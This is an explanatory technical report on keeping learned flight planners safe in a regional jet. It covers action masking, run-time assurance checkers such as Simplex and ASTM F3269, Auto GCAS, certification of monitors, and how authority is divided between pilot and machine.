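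To find K, engineers can start with every state that breaks no rule, then repeatedly remove each state in which every action could lead out of the set. In the valley, the first round removes states one step from the ridge with 2,000 feet or more to gain. The second round removes states two steps away with 3,000 feet or more to gain, because even the best action there leads to a state removed in the first round. When no more states can be removed, the remaining set is K. It contains the states in which the jet has at least one step left for each 1,000 feet it must gain.

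Disturbances make K smaller. If a downdraught could push the jet down 500 feet in any step, a climb would be guaranteed to gain only 500 feet per step. The jet would then need six steps to be sure of gaining 3,000 feet, so at three steps it would already be outside K.

Rastgoftar applies this method to altitude, speed, flight-path angle and mass, which give about 10,000 grid cells before pruning. The hard limits cover air pressure on the vehicle, load, heating and speed. Each cell that survives pruning allows between 1 and 20 of the 20 commands, with fewer near the limits. The resulting table has at most about 200,000 yes-or-no entries, or 25 kilobytes. A second program could check in one pass that each surviving cell has an allowed command and that each allowed command leads to a surviving cell.

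The table is weak as a proof because each cell is tested at a single representative state, although the vehicle may respond differently elsewhere in the cell, and because uncertainty is left to future work. The table also grows quickly. With ten values per variable, four variables give 10,000 cells and eight give 100 million.

Engineers often use approximations. Reachability analysis calculates a region that contains every state the aircraft could reach, or every state from which it could reach a target. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues, 2026) describes these regions with zonotopes, symmetrical shapes with flat sides that a computer can add together quickly enough to use in flight. Another method, model checking, explores a finite model exhaustively. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a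 tool that calculates the risk of each action in each state and removes actions whose risk is above a threshold. Its examples use thresholds of 0.01, 0.001 and zero. The first two would be far too high for a catastrophic failure condition in an airliner.

Some researchers train another network to judge which actions are safe. This scales better, but the second network is also machine-learned and so raises the same certification problem as the planner. *FAITH* (2026) states that its learned filter only approximates the one in its proof, so the proof does not guarantee that the deployed controller is safe. Grosvenor and colleagues argue that an AI may search for a safe action but "must never decide what counts as safe". This division seems right for certification.

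### Nine actions beside a mountain

Suppose the regional jet has high ground on its left and another aircraft above it. The ground rules out both left turns and the descent, and the traffic rules out the climb. The software removes these actions by masking, which sets their probabilities to zero and divides each remaining probability by the sum of those remaining, so that they add up to 1. The probabilities in this table are invented.

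| Action | Probability from the network | Removed because of | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep course | 0.20 | | 0.40 |
| Left 15 degrees | 0.10 | Terrain | 0 |
| Left 30 degrees | 0.05 | Terrain | 0 |
| Right 15 degrees | 0.15 | | 0.30 |
| Right 30 degrees | 0.05 | | 0.10 |
| Climb 1,000 feet | 0.05 | Traffic | 0 |
| Descend 1,000 feet | 0.30 | Terrain | 0 |
| Hold | 0.05 | | 0.10 |
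| Divert | 0.05 | | 0.10 |

Without the mask, the planner would have proposed the descent. With it, five actions remain and the planner proposes to keep course.

A line of storms then develops ahead and to the right, blocking the present course, both right turns, the holding pattern and the route to the diversion airport. No actions remain, so the masking formula divides zero by zero. Many programs avoid this by giving each excluded action a very large negative score and choosing the action with the highest score. But if all nine scores are the same, the program may return the first action on the list, which in this example is to keep course into the storm.

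The design therefore needs a last action that is always available. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* describes a system for cars in which adaptive cruise control takes over when no safe lane change remains. A jet cannot slow to a stop as a car can, so its last action must keep it flying. One option is to turn back into the air it has just crossed, which takes about 7 km of clear air to one side at 250 knots and 25 degrees of bank. If engineers include this turn in the calculation of K, the software will stop the jet from flying further into the gap before it runs out of room to turn.

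Because the storm may still grow faster than the model assumed, engineers need to decide in advance which limits the aircraft may exceed. Rastgoftar separates hard limits, which represent physical failure, from soft limits, which the vehicle can exceed and recover from. In the jet, terrain clearance would be a hard limit, while part of the recommended distance from a storm could be a soft one. The software could then restore a right turn that passes close to the storm and alert the pilot, but it would never restore the descent.

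### Masking in training and in flight

In reinforcement learning, methods that stop an agent from taking unsafe actions are often called shielding. Masking removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, while other methods check or change the choice afterwards. The survey by Krasowski and colleagues covers 47 works with hard safety guarantees and lists none that used masking on aerial vehicles.

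Developers can apply a mask during training, in flight or in both. In training, the mask has to restrict the value estimates the network learns from as well as the actions it takes. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state from the best action in the next state. If that estimate includes forbidden actions, the planner may head for a valley because it assigns a high value to a descent that the mask forbids. Rastgoftar avoids this by using only allowed actions in each update.

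If a mask is used only in training, nothing blocks the planner's unsafe proposals in flight, and the planner may have come to depend on the mask. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in simulation, using ten random seeds for each configuration. They then tested each agent 100 times, both with and without a safety layer. The layer replaced or corrected actions instead of masking them, but masking could plausibly create the same dependence.

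With one training algorithm and one type of layer, agents in the two-dimensional docking task succeeded in 92% of runs with the layer on and 34% with it off. When training penalised each intervention, the success rates were 73% and 46%. In three dimensions, penalised agents did about as well without the layer as with it, at 92% and 89%. The pendulum agents always succeeded, with or without the layer. How much agents depended on the layer also varied with the random seed, so developers would have to test each trained planner for dependence.

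Using a mask only in flight has a different drawback. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) cites earlier findings that an agent trained without a safety filter may keep attempting unsafe actions. A mask blocks those actions, but the planner then uses its second or third choice, which training may have done little to improve.

Most of the recent work applies the same restriction during both training and operation. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), on robots, calls this critical because the agent then learns strategies that seldom need correction. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that an agent filtered during training can still learn the best policy that respects the safety limits.

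Rastgoftar also uses the mask in both, with a simulated vehicle meant to cruise at 35,000 metres and 2,500 metres per second. In the plotted flight, the vehicle's flight-path angle starts outside the desired range, then returns to it and stays there, and the vehicle breaks no hard limit. The paper does not compare this with an unmasked planner, so it is unclear how much the mask contributed. The planner uses a table of values instead of a neural network, and the vehicle moves only in a vertical plane.

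For an airliner, applying the mask in both training and flight looks like the best choice. If the mask fails, however, the jet loses its protection and the planner's proposals may also get worse, so the system should disconnect the planner whenever the mask is unavailable. After an update to the mask, such as a new minimum altitude, the network no longer operates under the conditions in which it was trained, so developers may have to repeat some of the tests.

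### How a restriction can fail

A sequence of individually safe actions can be unsafe if the state omits a relevant variable. Each lap of a holding pattern may be safe, but after enough laps the jet won't have the fuel to reach its diversion airport. If K covers terrain and traffic but not fuel, the mask will keep allowing "hold". Engineers can fix this by adding fuel to the state or, more simply, by removing "hold" when the remaining fuel would not cover another lap, the diversion and the required reserve.

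Guaranteeing a safe action is harder when engineers calculate a separate K for each hazard to keep the tables small. Suppose the jet must climb to clear a ridge, but traffic above makes a climb unsafe. Each K guarantees a safe action for its own hazard, but there may be no action that is safe for both. Engineers have to calculate one K for both hazards together or reserve an escape that works for both.

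A wrong position estimate can make the mask remove the wrong actions. If the jet is 2 km closer to the mountain than its computer calculates, the mask may still allow an unsafe left turn. The usual remedy is to allow an action only if it is safe from every position within an assumed error limit, which works as long as the actual error stays within that limit. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) studies small drones with degraded satellite positioning. Its method adjusts the observations that a trained policy receives so that they still show a conflict. This extra caution can lengthen flights and let fewer drones use the airspace, especially when the position correction is large.

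*Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) shows how to bound the remaining risk, although it concerns simulated household tasks. If a sound check relies on several newly observed facts, the chance that it approves an infeasible plan is at most the sum of the chances that each fact is wrong. With five facts, each wrong once in 10,000 times, that limit is 1 in 2,000. To lower it, the aircraft needs better sensors or an independent source, such as a radio altimeter that measures height above the ground directly, because even a perfect calculation of K would leave the limit unchanged.

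The hazard model may also be incomplete. A mask can't protect the jet from a new radio mast that is missing from its terrain map. Krasowski and colleagues state that provably safe methods need a model that covers all the safety-relevant behaviour of the system and its surroundings. They note that designers often accept a weaker guarantee that excludes unavoidable accidents caused by others. Such a guarantee may help to establish who was at fault, but it does not protect passengers from those accidents.

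Designers can instead assume that others will behave in the worst possible way. In one example from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the shield assumes a hostile opponent, and the agent learns to avoid that opponent consistently. In busy airspace, however, a jet that had to allow for any possible turn by every nearby aircraft would have few permitted actions left. Engineers therefore have to choose which behaviour to allow for and justify the choice with traffic records. They can also have the software compare its predictions with what happens and alert the pilot when the two differ.

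Too much caution makes the planner less useful. Hadjiloizou and colleagues measured this by flying a small drone through a narrowing artificial canyon, where air reflected from the walls disturbed it. A learned controller proposed actions, and a conventional controller took over whenever safety software classified one as unsafe. The team made five flights with fixed worst-case limits on the disturbance and five with limits that the software learned in flight. In the canyon, the software classified 24.99% of the learned controller's actions as safe with the fixed limits and 63.1% with the limits learned in flight.

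The learned limits weaken the guarantee because they cover only three standard deviations on either side of the predicted average. Even if the disturbances followed a normal distribution exactly, about one in 370 would fall outside the limits. At the drone's 50 steps per second, that is about one every seven seconds in each direction of motion. Most of these would do no harm, but the proof doesn't cover them. Hadjiloizou and colleagues also say that the method does not handle a sudden push by a person. An airliner could use a more cautious version, in which engineers calculate separate sets for calm, moderate and severe wind before certification, and the software switches between them according to the measured conditions.

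## How does an independent checker accept, change or refuse a proposal?

Because a checker examines only the action the planner has chosen, it can run a more detailed calculation than software that has to evaluate all nine actions. It can also use different data and a different method, so it may catch an unsafe action that the mask did not remove.

### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

Engineers have worked on checkers of this kind since the 1990s. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the design to a 1998 paper by Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan, who called it the Simplex architecture. A complex, high-performance controller normally runs the system, and a simpler controller with stronger assurance takes over if the complex one misbehaves. In 2001, Sha described this as "using simplicity to control complexity".

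The simple controller has a much easier job than the complex one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which applies Simplex to controllers that use foundation models (the large general-purpose networks behind chatbots), stresses that the simple controller only has to maintain or restore safety. In the regional jet, it could climb away from the ground and level off without choosing an airport.

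Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) called this design run-time assurance in 2013. NASA then developed a version with several monitors. According to Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, after the FAA heard about NASA's concept, ASTM set up a working group to capture it in a standard and published the first edition in October 2017.

The second edition is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually called F3269-21. ASTM wrote it for drones and says only that it may apply to aspects of crewed aircraft, so the manufacturer of the regional jet would need the regulator's agreement to use it.

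### The parts of the standard

F3269-21 calls the planner a complex function and surrounds it with four assured parts. The table lists all five in the order they operate, with levels for a jet in which a bad proposal could cause a catastrophe.

| Part | Its job in the regional jet | What it must guarantee | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Compares sensor readings with one another | The other assured parts receive only validated data | A |
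| Complex function | The learned planner proposes an action | Nothing | None in F3269-21, but at least C under the airliner rules |
| Safety monitor | Predicts where the action leads and selects the source of the next command | It detects a dangerous action early enough for the fallback to work | A |
| Switch | Passes one command to the autopilot | Only the selected source controls the aircraft | A |
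| Recovery function | Flies the fallback, such as a climb | The aircraft stays in a safe state wherever the planner may operate | A |

ASTM leaves the assurance level of the assured parts to the safety assessment. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that these parts need the same level that the complex function itself would have needed.

The input manager checks for readings that contradict each other. Suppose the barometric altitude drops by 1,000 feet in one second while the accelerometers show level flight. No airliner can descend at 60,000 feet per minute, so the input manager rejects the altitude reading. The standard calls this a dynamic consistency check, and it works only if the measurements are independent.

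The safety monitor uses two kinds of limit. The aircraft must never cross a predefined bound, and ASTM counts any crossing as a failure of the whole run-time assurance system. The trigger threshold lies inside the bound so that the fallback has room to act. The monitor can check the planner's output, the aircraft's behaviour or both. A planner needs both, because checking the output stops a bad turn before it begins, and watching the aircraft reveals when the autopilot flies an accepted turn badly.

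The planner's output can also harm the monitor directly. A heading of 4,000 degrees, or text where the program expects a number, might crash software that doesn't allow for it. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore advise designers to keep unassured data from corrupting the monitor.

Before flight, the designers list the conditions in which they want the planner to operate. Each condition needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can deal with it. If either is missing, the designers have to develop it or keep the planner off in that condition. For example, if nobody has established how well the jet climbs with ice on its wings, the planner must stay off in icing conditions.

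ASTM lists rapid updates as a benefit because the manufacturer can improve the complex function with few changes to the original approval. This is useful for a planner that the manufacturer retrains every year. But a new network may make different errors, so the developers would still have to measure how often the checker refuses the network's proposals and how often it misses an unsafe one.

### Four verdicts and their rules

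F3269-21 describes a monitor that selects which source controls the aircraft, so in effect it accepts or refuses a proposal. Other designs can also change a proposal or, when there is a pilot in the cockpit, refer it to the pilot. These rules would suit the regional jet.

| Verdict | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The predicted path stays within every limit, and the fallback would still work at the next check | A 15-degree turn in clear air |
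| Change | The proposal breaks a limit, but a command close to it breaks none and serves the same purpose | A descent at 1,500 feet per minute becomes one at 900 |
| Refuse and fall back | No such command exists, or the checker lacks valid data | A descent towards a ridge |
| Refer to the pilot | The path stays within every limit, but the choice depends on something the rules don't cover, and there is time to wait | A diversion to an airport with little help for a sick passenger |

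Before accepting a proposal, the checker predicts the aircraft's state at the next check, for the same reason that engineers calculate the controlled invariant set K. But it only has to simulate the fallback from that one state, rather than calculate the whole set in advance. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) calls this method model predictive shielding.

A refusal need not cause an abrupt manoeuvre. If the jet is cruising safely and the planner proposes a bad descent, the mildest fallback is to keep cruising. The jet has to climb only if its present path has also become unsafe.

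*Glass Box at Orbit* (Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav, 2026) gives explicit rules for a checker on a simulated small satellite that is out of contact with the ground for most of each orbit. The checker tests each action against six constraints, such as a battery charge above 20% and a collision probability below 1 in 10,000, and approves an action that meets all six. If an action breaks a constraint but the severity is below a set threshold, the checker substitutes a safe default and queues a report for the operators. Above the threshold, it cancels the command and may put the satellite into a safe mode. An airliner needs a similar default for proposals referred to the pilot, who may not answer in time.

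The standard also allows a human to act as the recovery function. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an example from an FAA specialist in which a machine-learning autopilot has an automatic fallback and the pilot is a second one. The pilot can disconnect the autopilot or take the yoke.

### Changing a proposal as little as possible

To change a proposal, the checker looks for the nearest command that keeps the safety margin from shrinking too fast. Let uₚ be the proposed command, u the changed one and h the margin. The filter finds the u that minimises

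|u − uₚ|², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The condition is the control-barrier rule from the previous section. In many models of flight, the margin changes at a rate of p + q·u, where p is the part that the command does not affect and q describes the effect of each part of the command. If the proposal already satisfies the rule, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise, the answer is

u = uₚ + q(−αh − p − q·uₚ)/|q|².

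Suppose the jet is 900 feet above its minimum altitude, α is 1 per minute and the planner proposes a descent at 1,500 feet per minute. The command is the vertical speed, so p = 0 and q = 1. The formula gives −1,500 + (−900 + 1,500) = −900, a descent at 900 feet per minute. After a minute, the jet is about 330 feet above the minimum and may descend no faster than about 330 feet per minute. In this model, it approaches the minimum more and more slowly and never crosses it.

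The calculation assumes the jet can follow the new command. If the jet is already descending fast near the minimum, the wings may not be able to slow its descent in time. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by calculating the margin from a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. The software simulates the manoeuvre from the current state and records the smallest margin along the way. It also checks that the manoeuvre ends in a condition the backup controller can maintain. If both results are positive, the aircraft can still escape.

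This system, called Guardrails, then blends the pilot's command with the backup command. The backup's share is zero far from the limit and rises to one as the margin runs out. Blending takes less computing than finding the nearest safe command, though the result is not exactly that command. Singletary and colleagues tested the system on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights, with limits on g-forces, altitude and position. It kept the aircraft within all of these limits, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The flights are good evidence that a filter can work on a full-size aircraft, though 14 scenarios are few and a human supplied the commands.

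A filter is better suited to changing a number, such as a rate of descent, than an action chosen from a list. If the planner proposes a 30-degree right turn to avoid a storm and traffic makes that turn unsafe, the nearest action is a 15-degree turn, which clears the traffic but may lead into the storm. "Nearest" also has no sensible meaning for a rejected diversion, because the closest airport on the map may have no suitable runway. For the nine-action planner, it would be safer to refuse the proposal, remove that action from the list and ask for another.

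### The latest safe moment to refuse

If the checker refuses too late, even a perfect fallback can't save the aircraft. Suppose the jet is descending at 20 metres per second, or about 3,900 feet per minute. Switching to the fallback takes t = 1.5 seconds, and the pull-up then gives a net upward acceleration of a = 0.5 g, or 4.9 metres per second squared. The jet loses

vt + v²/(2a) = 20 × 1.5 + 20²/(2 × 4.9) = 30 + 41 = 71 metres.

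The checker therefore has to refuse while the jet is at least 71 metres above the lowest permitted height. The 2017 edition of the standard, which ASTM has since revised, divides the delay before the manoeuvre into the time to process the sensor data, the time to decide and the time before the fallback begins to move the aircraft. Together these must fit into the 1.5 seconds. The pull-up takes another four seconds.

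The height needed depends strongly on the rate of descent. At 40 metres per second, the jet needs 60 + 163 = 223 metres. Rising ground also increases the height needed. If the jet flies at 250 knots over terrain that rises one metre in ten, the ground beneath it rises at about 13 metres per second, and the height needed grows from 71 to about 160 metres. If the checker runs only once a second, it must also allow for the 20 metres that the jet can lose between two checks.

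Waiting ten seconds for a pilot's ruling adds another 200 metres of descent, for a total of 271. If the jet is 300 metres above the limit, the checker can refer the proposal to the pilot and still fall back if no answer comes, but 200 metres is too little. The jet loses the extra 200 metres only if it keeps descending while the pilot decides. If the autopilot levels off first, waiting uses almost no height, so a checker should refer a descent before it begins.

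### Auto GCAS, a checker in service

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has been in service on American F-16 fighters since 2014. It supervises a human pilot and takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It contains no learned planner. Controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground, accounts for 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths (Weber, 2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*).

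AFRL explains that the system uses GPS and a digital terrain database to scan the ground around the aircraft's present and projected position. Hook and Skoog write that the software estimates the path an escape manoeuvre would follow, adds an allowance for uncertainty and compares the path with a simplified terrain profile. When the escape path comes too close to that profile, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up.

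The system waits as long as it can to avoid nuisance activations. A pilot who means to fly low will normally pull up before the system has to. Air Force Magazine reports that in the system's first save, during a steep strafing attack, it activated "at the very last possible second". A fighter can wait because it can pull up hard. Stopping a descent of 20 metres per second takes 5 metres at a net acceleration of 4 g, but 41 metres at 0.5 g. An airliner can't pull up as hard, so its checker would have to act earlier and would interrupt more descents that would have ended safely.

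According to Defence Blog, the pilot can override Auto GCAS but doesn't need to activate it, so it also protects a pilot who is distracted or unconscious. Host reports in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* that on the F-35A, the system first prompts the pilot to act, then temporarily takes control if the pilot doesn't respond.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The page is undated, so the total may have grown. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, had earlier counted 10 pilots and 9 aircraft. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reported that the Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system.

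During development, the system performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 test flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If those pull-ups resembled the ones needed in service, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 560 would fail. In a fighter, a last defence that reliable is much better than none. An airliner whose planner often made dangerous proposals would need a much more reliable checker.

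Auto GCAS is the best evidence that an automatic checker can take control from a pilot and save lives. But it has a simpler task than the planner's checker would have. It guards against one hazard with one kind of escape and doesn't have to judge whether a diversion or a turn around a storm is sensible.

### Certifying the checker itself

Using a checker shifts much of the certification work from the planner to the checker, whose software therefore has to meet DO-178C. *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, by Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues, examines how RTLola could help. RTLola is a language for writing monitoring rules as formulas over data streams, and a compiler translates the formulas into program code.

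One example is a monitor for a system that detects and avoids other aircraft. Most airliners broadcast their position by a radio signal called ADS-B, but the signal can be wrong or forged. The monitor compares it with an independent measurement from another sensor. Among other things, the two ranges must agree within a quarter of a nautical mile and the two altitudes within 200 feet. Another rule requires at least one valid report every ten seconds. An engineer can write that rule in RTLola with one formula that counts the reports in the last ten seconds and one line that raises an alarm if the count is zero.

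Before generating code, the RTLola software checks that no formula depends on its own current result, works out the order of calculation and determines how much memory each stream needs. Each written requirement has a number, which the compiler copies into the code. A reviewer can therefore follow a requirement from the text to the formula to the code that implements it, a kind of trace that a neural network lacks.

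Torens and colleagues explain how their approach would help with 16 of the 71 DO-178C objectives at Level A. They present a route to approval but don't report that a regulator has accepted it. They also leave to future work how to certify the logic that decides what to do after an alarm.

A formal language doesn't ensure that the engineers wrote the right rule. One requirement in the published example is that the bearing error must not exceed 0.8 degrees when the other aircraft is more than 14 nautical miles away. As printed, the formula is true when the error is greater than 0.8, and the alarm sounds when the formula is false. The monitor would therefore raise the alarm for acceptable errors and not for excessive ones. The example is not flight software, but a compiler would translate the same mistake into a real monitor, so reviewers and tests would have to find it.

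In this example, the monitor can also change a proposal by passing on only the advice that the data support. For instance, it can allow only horizontal manoeuvres if it finds the other aircraft's altitude data unreliable.

### Flight tests with several hazards at once

Auto GCAS has one fallback, but a planner's checker may have to choose among several. NASA tested such a checker on small drones, as Ancel, Moore and colleagues report in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*. A separate computer monitored a commercial autopilot that had not gone through aviation's assurance process. In 61 flights between August 2021 and July 2022, the computer only recorded what it would have done. In another 54 flights, up to October 2023, it could command the autopilot.

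The software used a fixed order of priority.

| Priority | Fallback | Examples of what triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Land immediately | Poor satellite navigation, or less than 200 seconds of battery left |
| 2 | Fly to an assigned landing point | Loss of the pilot's radio link |
| 3 | Hover | An obstacle within 50 feet |

The software also estimated the harm to people below if the drone fell, and chose one of the two landings when the risk was high enough. The hover was in effect a referral, since it kept the drone in place while the pilot took over. A jet can't hover, so its closest equivalent is level flight or a holding pattern, if there is room.

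In one flight, the drone neared a virtual building and a virtual crowd at the same time. The software received one recommendation to hover and another to fly to the landing point, and correctly chose the landing point because it had the higher priority. After such interventions, the pilot regained control with a switch that cut off the computer's commands.

These flights show that the software could detect several hazards at once and apply its priorities. They are weaker evidence for the whole design because, as Ancel and colleagues state, the buildings and crowds were simulated and every fallback was a mode of the same commercial autopilot that the computer was supposed to guard against. A complete system would need an independent, highly assured controller in case the autopilot failed.

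### Checking language models and other learned planners

Recent designs apply the same arrangement to planners that produce text. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes a server that passes a language model's commands to a drone and treats the model as untrusted. The server checks every command, requires confirmation for some, and enforces a geographic boundary independently of the model. In more than 1,000 simulated flights, eight of the eleven models completed at least 90% of the six flying missions. In 110 trials of the boundary, no drone left the permitted zone.

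The boundary result is encouraging because the protection did not depend on which model gave the commands. But 110 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.7% per attempt, and a boundary is among the easiest hazards to check. The server might not stop a pointless or badly timed flight inside the zone.

Grosvenor and colleagues add a second check after the rules engine's veto, requiring a validated algorithm, such as one for detecting and avoiding traffic, to confirm the action. They argue that a learned model's confidence in its answer can't replace either check, because a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence in conditions its training didn't cover.

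*Glass Box at Orbit* partly departs from this principle, because one of its six constraints blocks an action when the network's own output is too uncertain. This test may catch some damaged networks with little extra computation. However, it depends more on the network than the tests of battery charge or temperature do, so a safety argument shouldn't rely on it alone. The checker is also fast. Barma and colleagues show that its computation grows with the number of constraints, not the size of the network.

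### Missed hazards and false alarms

Like a mask, a checker can only find hazards that its rules and data cover. Engineers can add monitors, and Hook and Skoog prefer several simple ones to a single complex one because each is easier to verify. Using several monitors also makes it easier to add protection against a new hazard, but only once someone has recognised it. The standard's coverage analysis has the same limit, because the designers choose which conditions to examine.

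Even for a known hazard, the checker's prediction will be slightly wrong. Suppose the error in the predicted height follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 metres. If the engineers add 45 metres to the 71 calculated above, the aircraft will still go below the limit in about 1 of every 740 pull-ups that start at the last moment. To reduce this to 1 in 100,000, they need to add about 64 metres. Large errors may be more common in practice than in a normal distribution, so the engineers should add more than this.

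Each extra metre also makes the checker refuse more descents that would have been safe. Because unsafe proposals are rare, false refusals can outnumber correct ones. Suppose the planner makes a proposal every five seconds, or 7.2 million in 10,000 hours. If one of these is unsafe and the checker wrongly refuses 1 in 100,000 of the others, there will be about 72 false refusals for each correct one. The 2017 edition of the standard called for manufacturers to minimise false refusals because they undermine users' confidence.

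More accurate prediction is the best remedy because it reduces both kinds of error. Engineers can also let the checker respond in stages. It could refer a doubtful proposal to the crew while the aircraft has plenty of height, then change the proposal if necessary, and fall back only at the end. This would turn many false refusals into minor interruptions, although frequent referrals would take up the crew's attention.

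Repeated switching is another risk. Suppose the checker refuses a descent and the fallback climbs 50 metres. The aircraft is now safe, so the checker returns control to the planner, which proposes the same descent again. To stop the cycle, engineers can require a larger margin for returning control than for taking it away. For example, the checker might take over at 135 metres and hand back only after the jet has stayed above 250 metres for 30 seconds. The system could also disconnect the planner after several refusals. The 2017 edition supported this by treating repeated use of a fallback in one flight as a possible sign that the complex function was not working properly. A blended filter such as Guardrails reduces the problem because it has no sudden switch between two controllers.

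### Shared sensors and unsafe fallbacks

*Towards Safe World Models* warns that a filter and a planner can fail together (a common-cause failure) when both use the same corrupted camera images or map. The usual remedy is to give the checker a separate data source or to have the input manager compare several sources.

Aviation already has a rule of this kind for ADS-B. Torens and colleagues quote an FAA position that a drone's system may manoeuvre automatically to avoid traffic only if a second sensor has confirmed the traffic's broadcast location. A planner's checker could similarly compare the map with radio altimeter readings, although the altimeter measures only what is below the aircraft and doesn't help much with a cliff ahead.

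The fallback can also be dangerous in some states. A pull-up with a net acceleration of 0.5 g requires lift equal to 1.5 times the jet's weight, which raises the stalling speed by a factor of √1.5, or about 1.22. Airliners typically approach to land at about 1.23 times their normal stalling speed, so this pull-up would leave almost no margin above the stall. The checker needs a gentler fallback for the approach, such as a go-around with more thrust, and has to trigger it earlier.

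Other dangers come from the surroundings, such as traffic above a climbing jet. NASA's drone software allowed an immediate landing from any state. In one test flight, it commanded one over a dense virtual crowd, in a narrow gap between two virtual buildings. A controlled landing there may still have been better than a fall, but we can't conclude from a fixed order of priority that landing is better in every case.

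Hook and Skoog's architecture instead compares the consequences of the hazards and responds to the worst, putting human life ahead of the aircraft and the aircraft ahead of the mission. This is more flexible, but the comparison becomes part of the safety-critical software and needs the same assurance as the monitors. For the regional jet, a simpler solution is for the checker to accept a proposal only if at least one tested escape would remain.

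## Who has the final decision, the pilot or the machine?

After the checker accepts a proposal, someone must still decide whether the aircraft carries it out. Aviation law gives that authority to the pilot in command, who is responsible for the flight, but a designer can build the pilot's authority into the regional jet in three ways. The jet can wait for the pilot's consent, go ahead unless the pilot objects, or act at once and leave the pilot to intervene later. All three may produce the same flight when the crew is attentive and the day is calm, and they differ most when the pilot doesn't respond.

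### What happens when the pilot is silent

| Arrangement | If time runs out with no answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The proposal lapses and the aircraft keeps its present path | The present path may be the dangerous one |
| Veto | The aircraft carries out the proposal | A pilot who is busy or asleep approves everything |
| Later intervention | The aircraft continues an action it has already begun | Some actions are hard to undo |

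The pilot needs enough time to consent to a proposal or veto it. If the pilot needs R seconds to understand the proposal and the autopilot needs d seconds to begin the manoeuvre, the latest safe moment to begin must be at least R + d seconds away. Suppose R is 20 and d is 2. A jet at 250 knots that has 10 km left before it must turn away from a storm has about 78 seconds, so the planner can propose the turn and repeat the proposal if the pilot misses it. If converging traffic leaves only 15 seconds, neither consent nor a veto is realistic.

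A proposal also goes out of date. The jet flies about 2.6 km in 20 seconds, so a turn that was safe when it appeared on the display may be unsafe by the time the pilot accepts it. The checker therefore has to check the turn again at that moment, and the display has to remove expired proposals.

Whether a pilot's silence should count as approval or refusal depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose that, of 10,000 proposals that the checker has accepted, 20 are urgently needed and 2 are harmful, and that the pilot fails to answer 5% of each kind. If the jet acts only with the pilot's consent, it misses one needed action on average. If it acts unless the pilot vetoes the proposal, it carries out an average of 0.1 harmful actions, a tenth as many mistakes. But if the checker also monitors the current path and its fallback prevents danger in 99% of the missed cases, requiring consent leaves 0.01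 dangerous cases, fewer than the veto does. These numbers are invented, and a uniform 5% rate is unrealistic because a crew is most likely to miss a message when something else has already gone wrong.

Later intervention works best for actions that the pilot can reverse with little loss. A wrong 15-degree turn wastes a little fuel. The pilot can reverse a wrong diversion only while the jet has enough fuel to reach its original destination, and may have only a few seconds to reverse a descent towards high ground.

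### EASA's levels, from 1A to 3B

EASA's scale ranks AI by how much authority passes to it. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary for non-experts of EASA's June 2026 draft guidance, explains that the levels depend on whether a person deals directly with the AI, who makes the decision, and how much authority the AI has. Level 0 covers background analysis. The table places the nine-action planner at each higher level.

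| Level | Meaning | The planner in the regional jet |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The AI sharpens what a person perceives | It shows where each of the nine actions would lead and recommends none |
| 1B | The AI helps a person choose | It recommends a right turn, and the pilot decides and sets the heading |
| 2A | Cooperation: the AI acts towards the person's goal, and the person can override it at any moment | The pilot asks for a route north of the storm, and the planner selects turns that the autopilot flies |
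| 2B | Collaboration: person and AI share a goal and an understanding of the situation | The planner and the crew exchange suggestions and divide the work, and either can begin a change of route |
| 3A | The AI has full authority, and a person at a distance can step in when alerted | The planner selects the route, and a person on the ground responds to alarms |
| 3B | No person is involved in the operation | The planner selects the route and nobody can overrule it |

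The same network could be classified at any of these levels, depending on what the rest of the aircraft does with its output. A system that needs the pilot's consent is usually at Level 1B. If the autopilot flies the turn after the pilot presses "accept", the system is closer to 2A, because the machine carries out the pilot's decision. A system that lets the pilot veto a decision or intervene later fits Level 2, where, according to Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, a person monitors the system and can intervene in every decision or action. At 3A the person can override the system but doesn't follow each decision, and at 3B the person can't override it.

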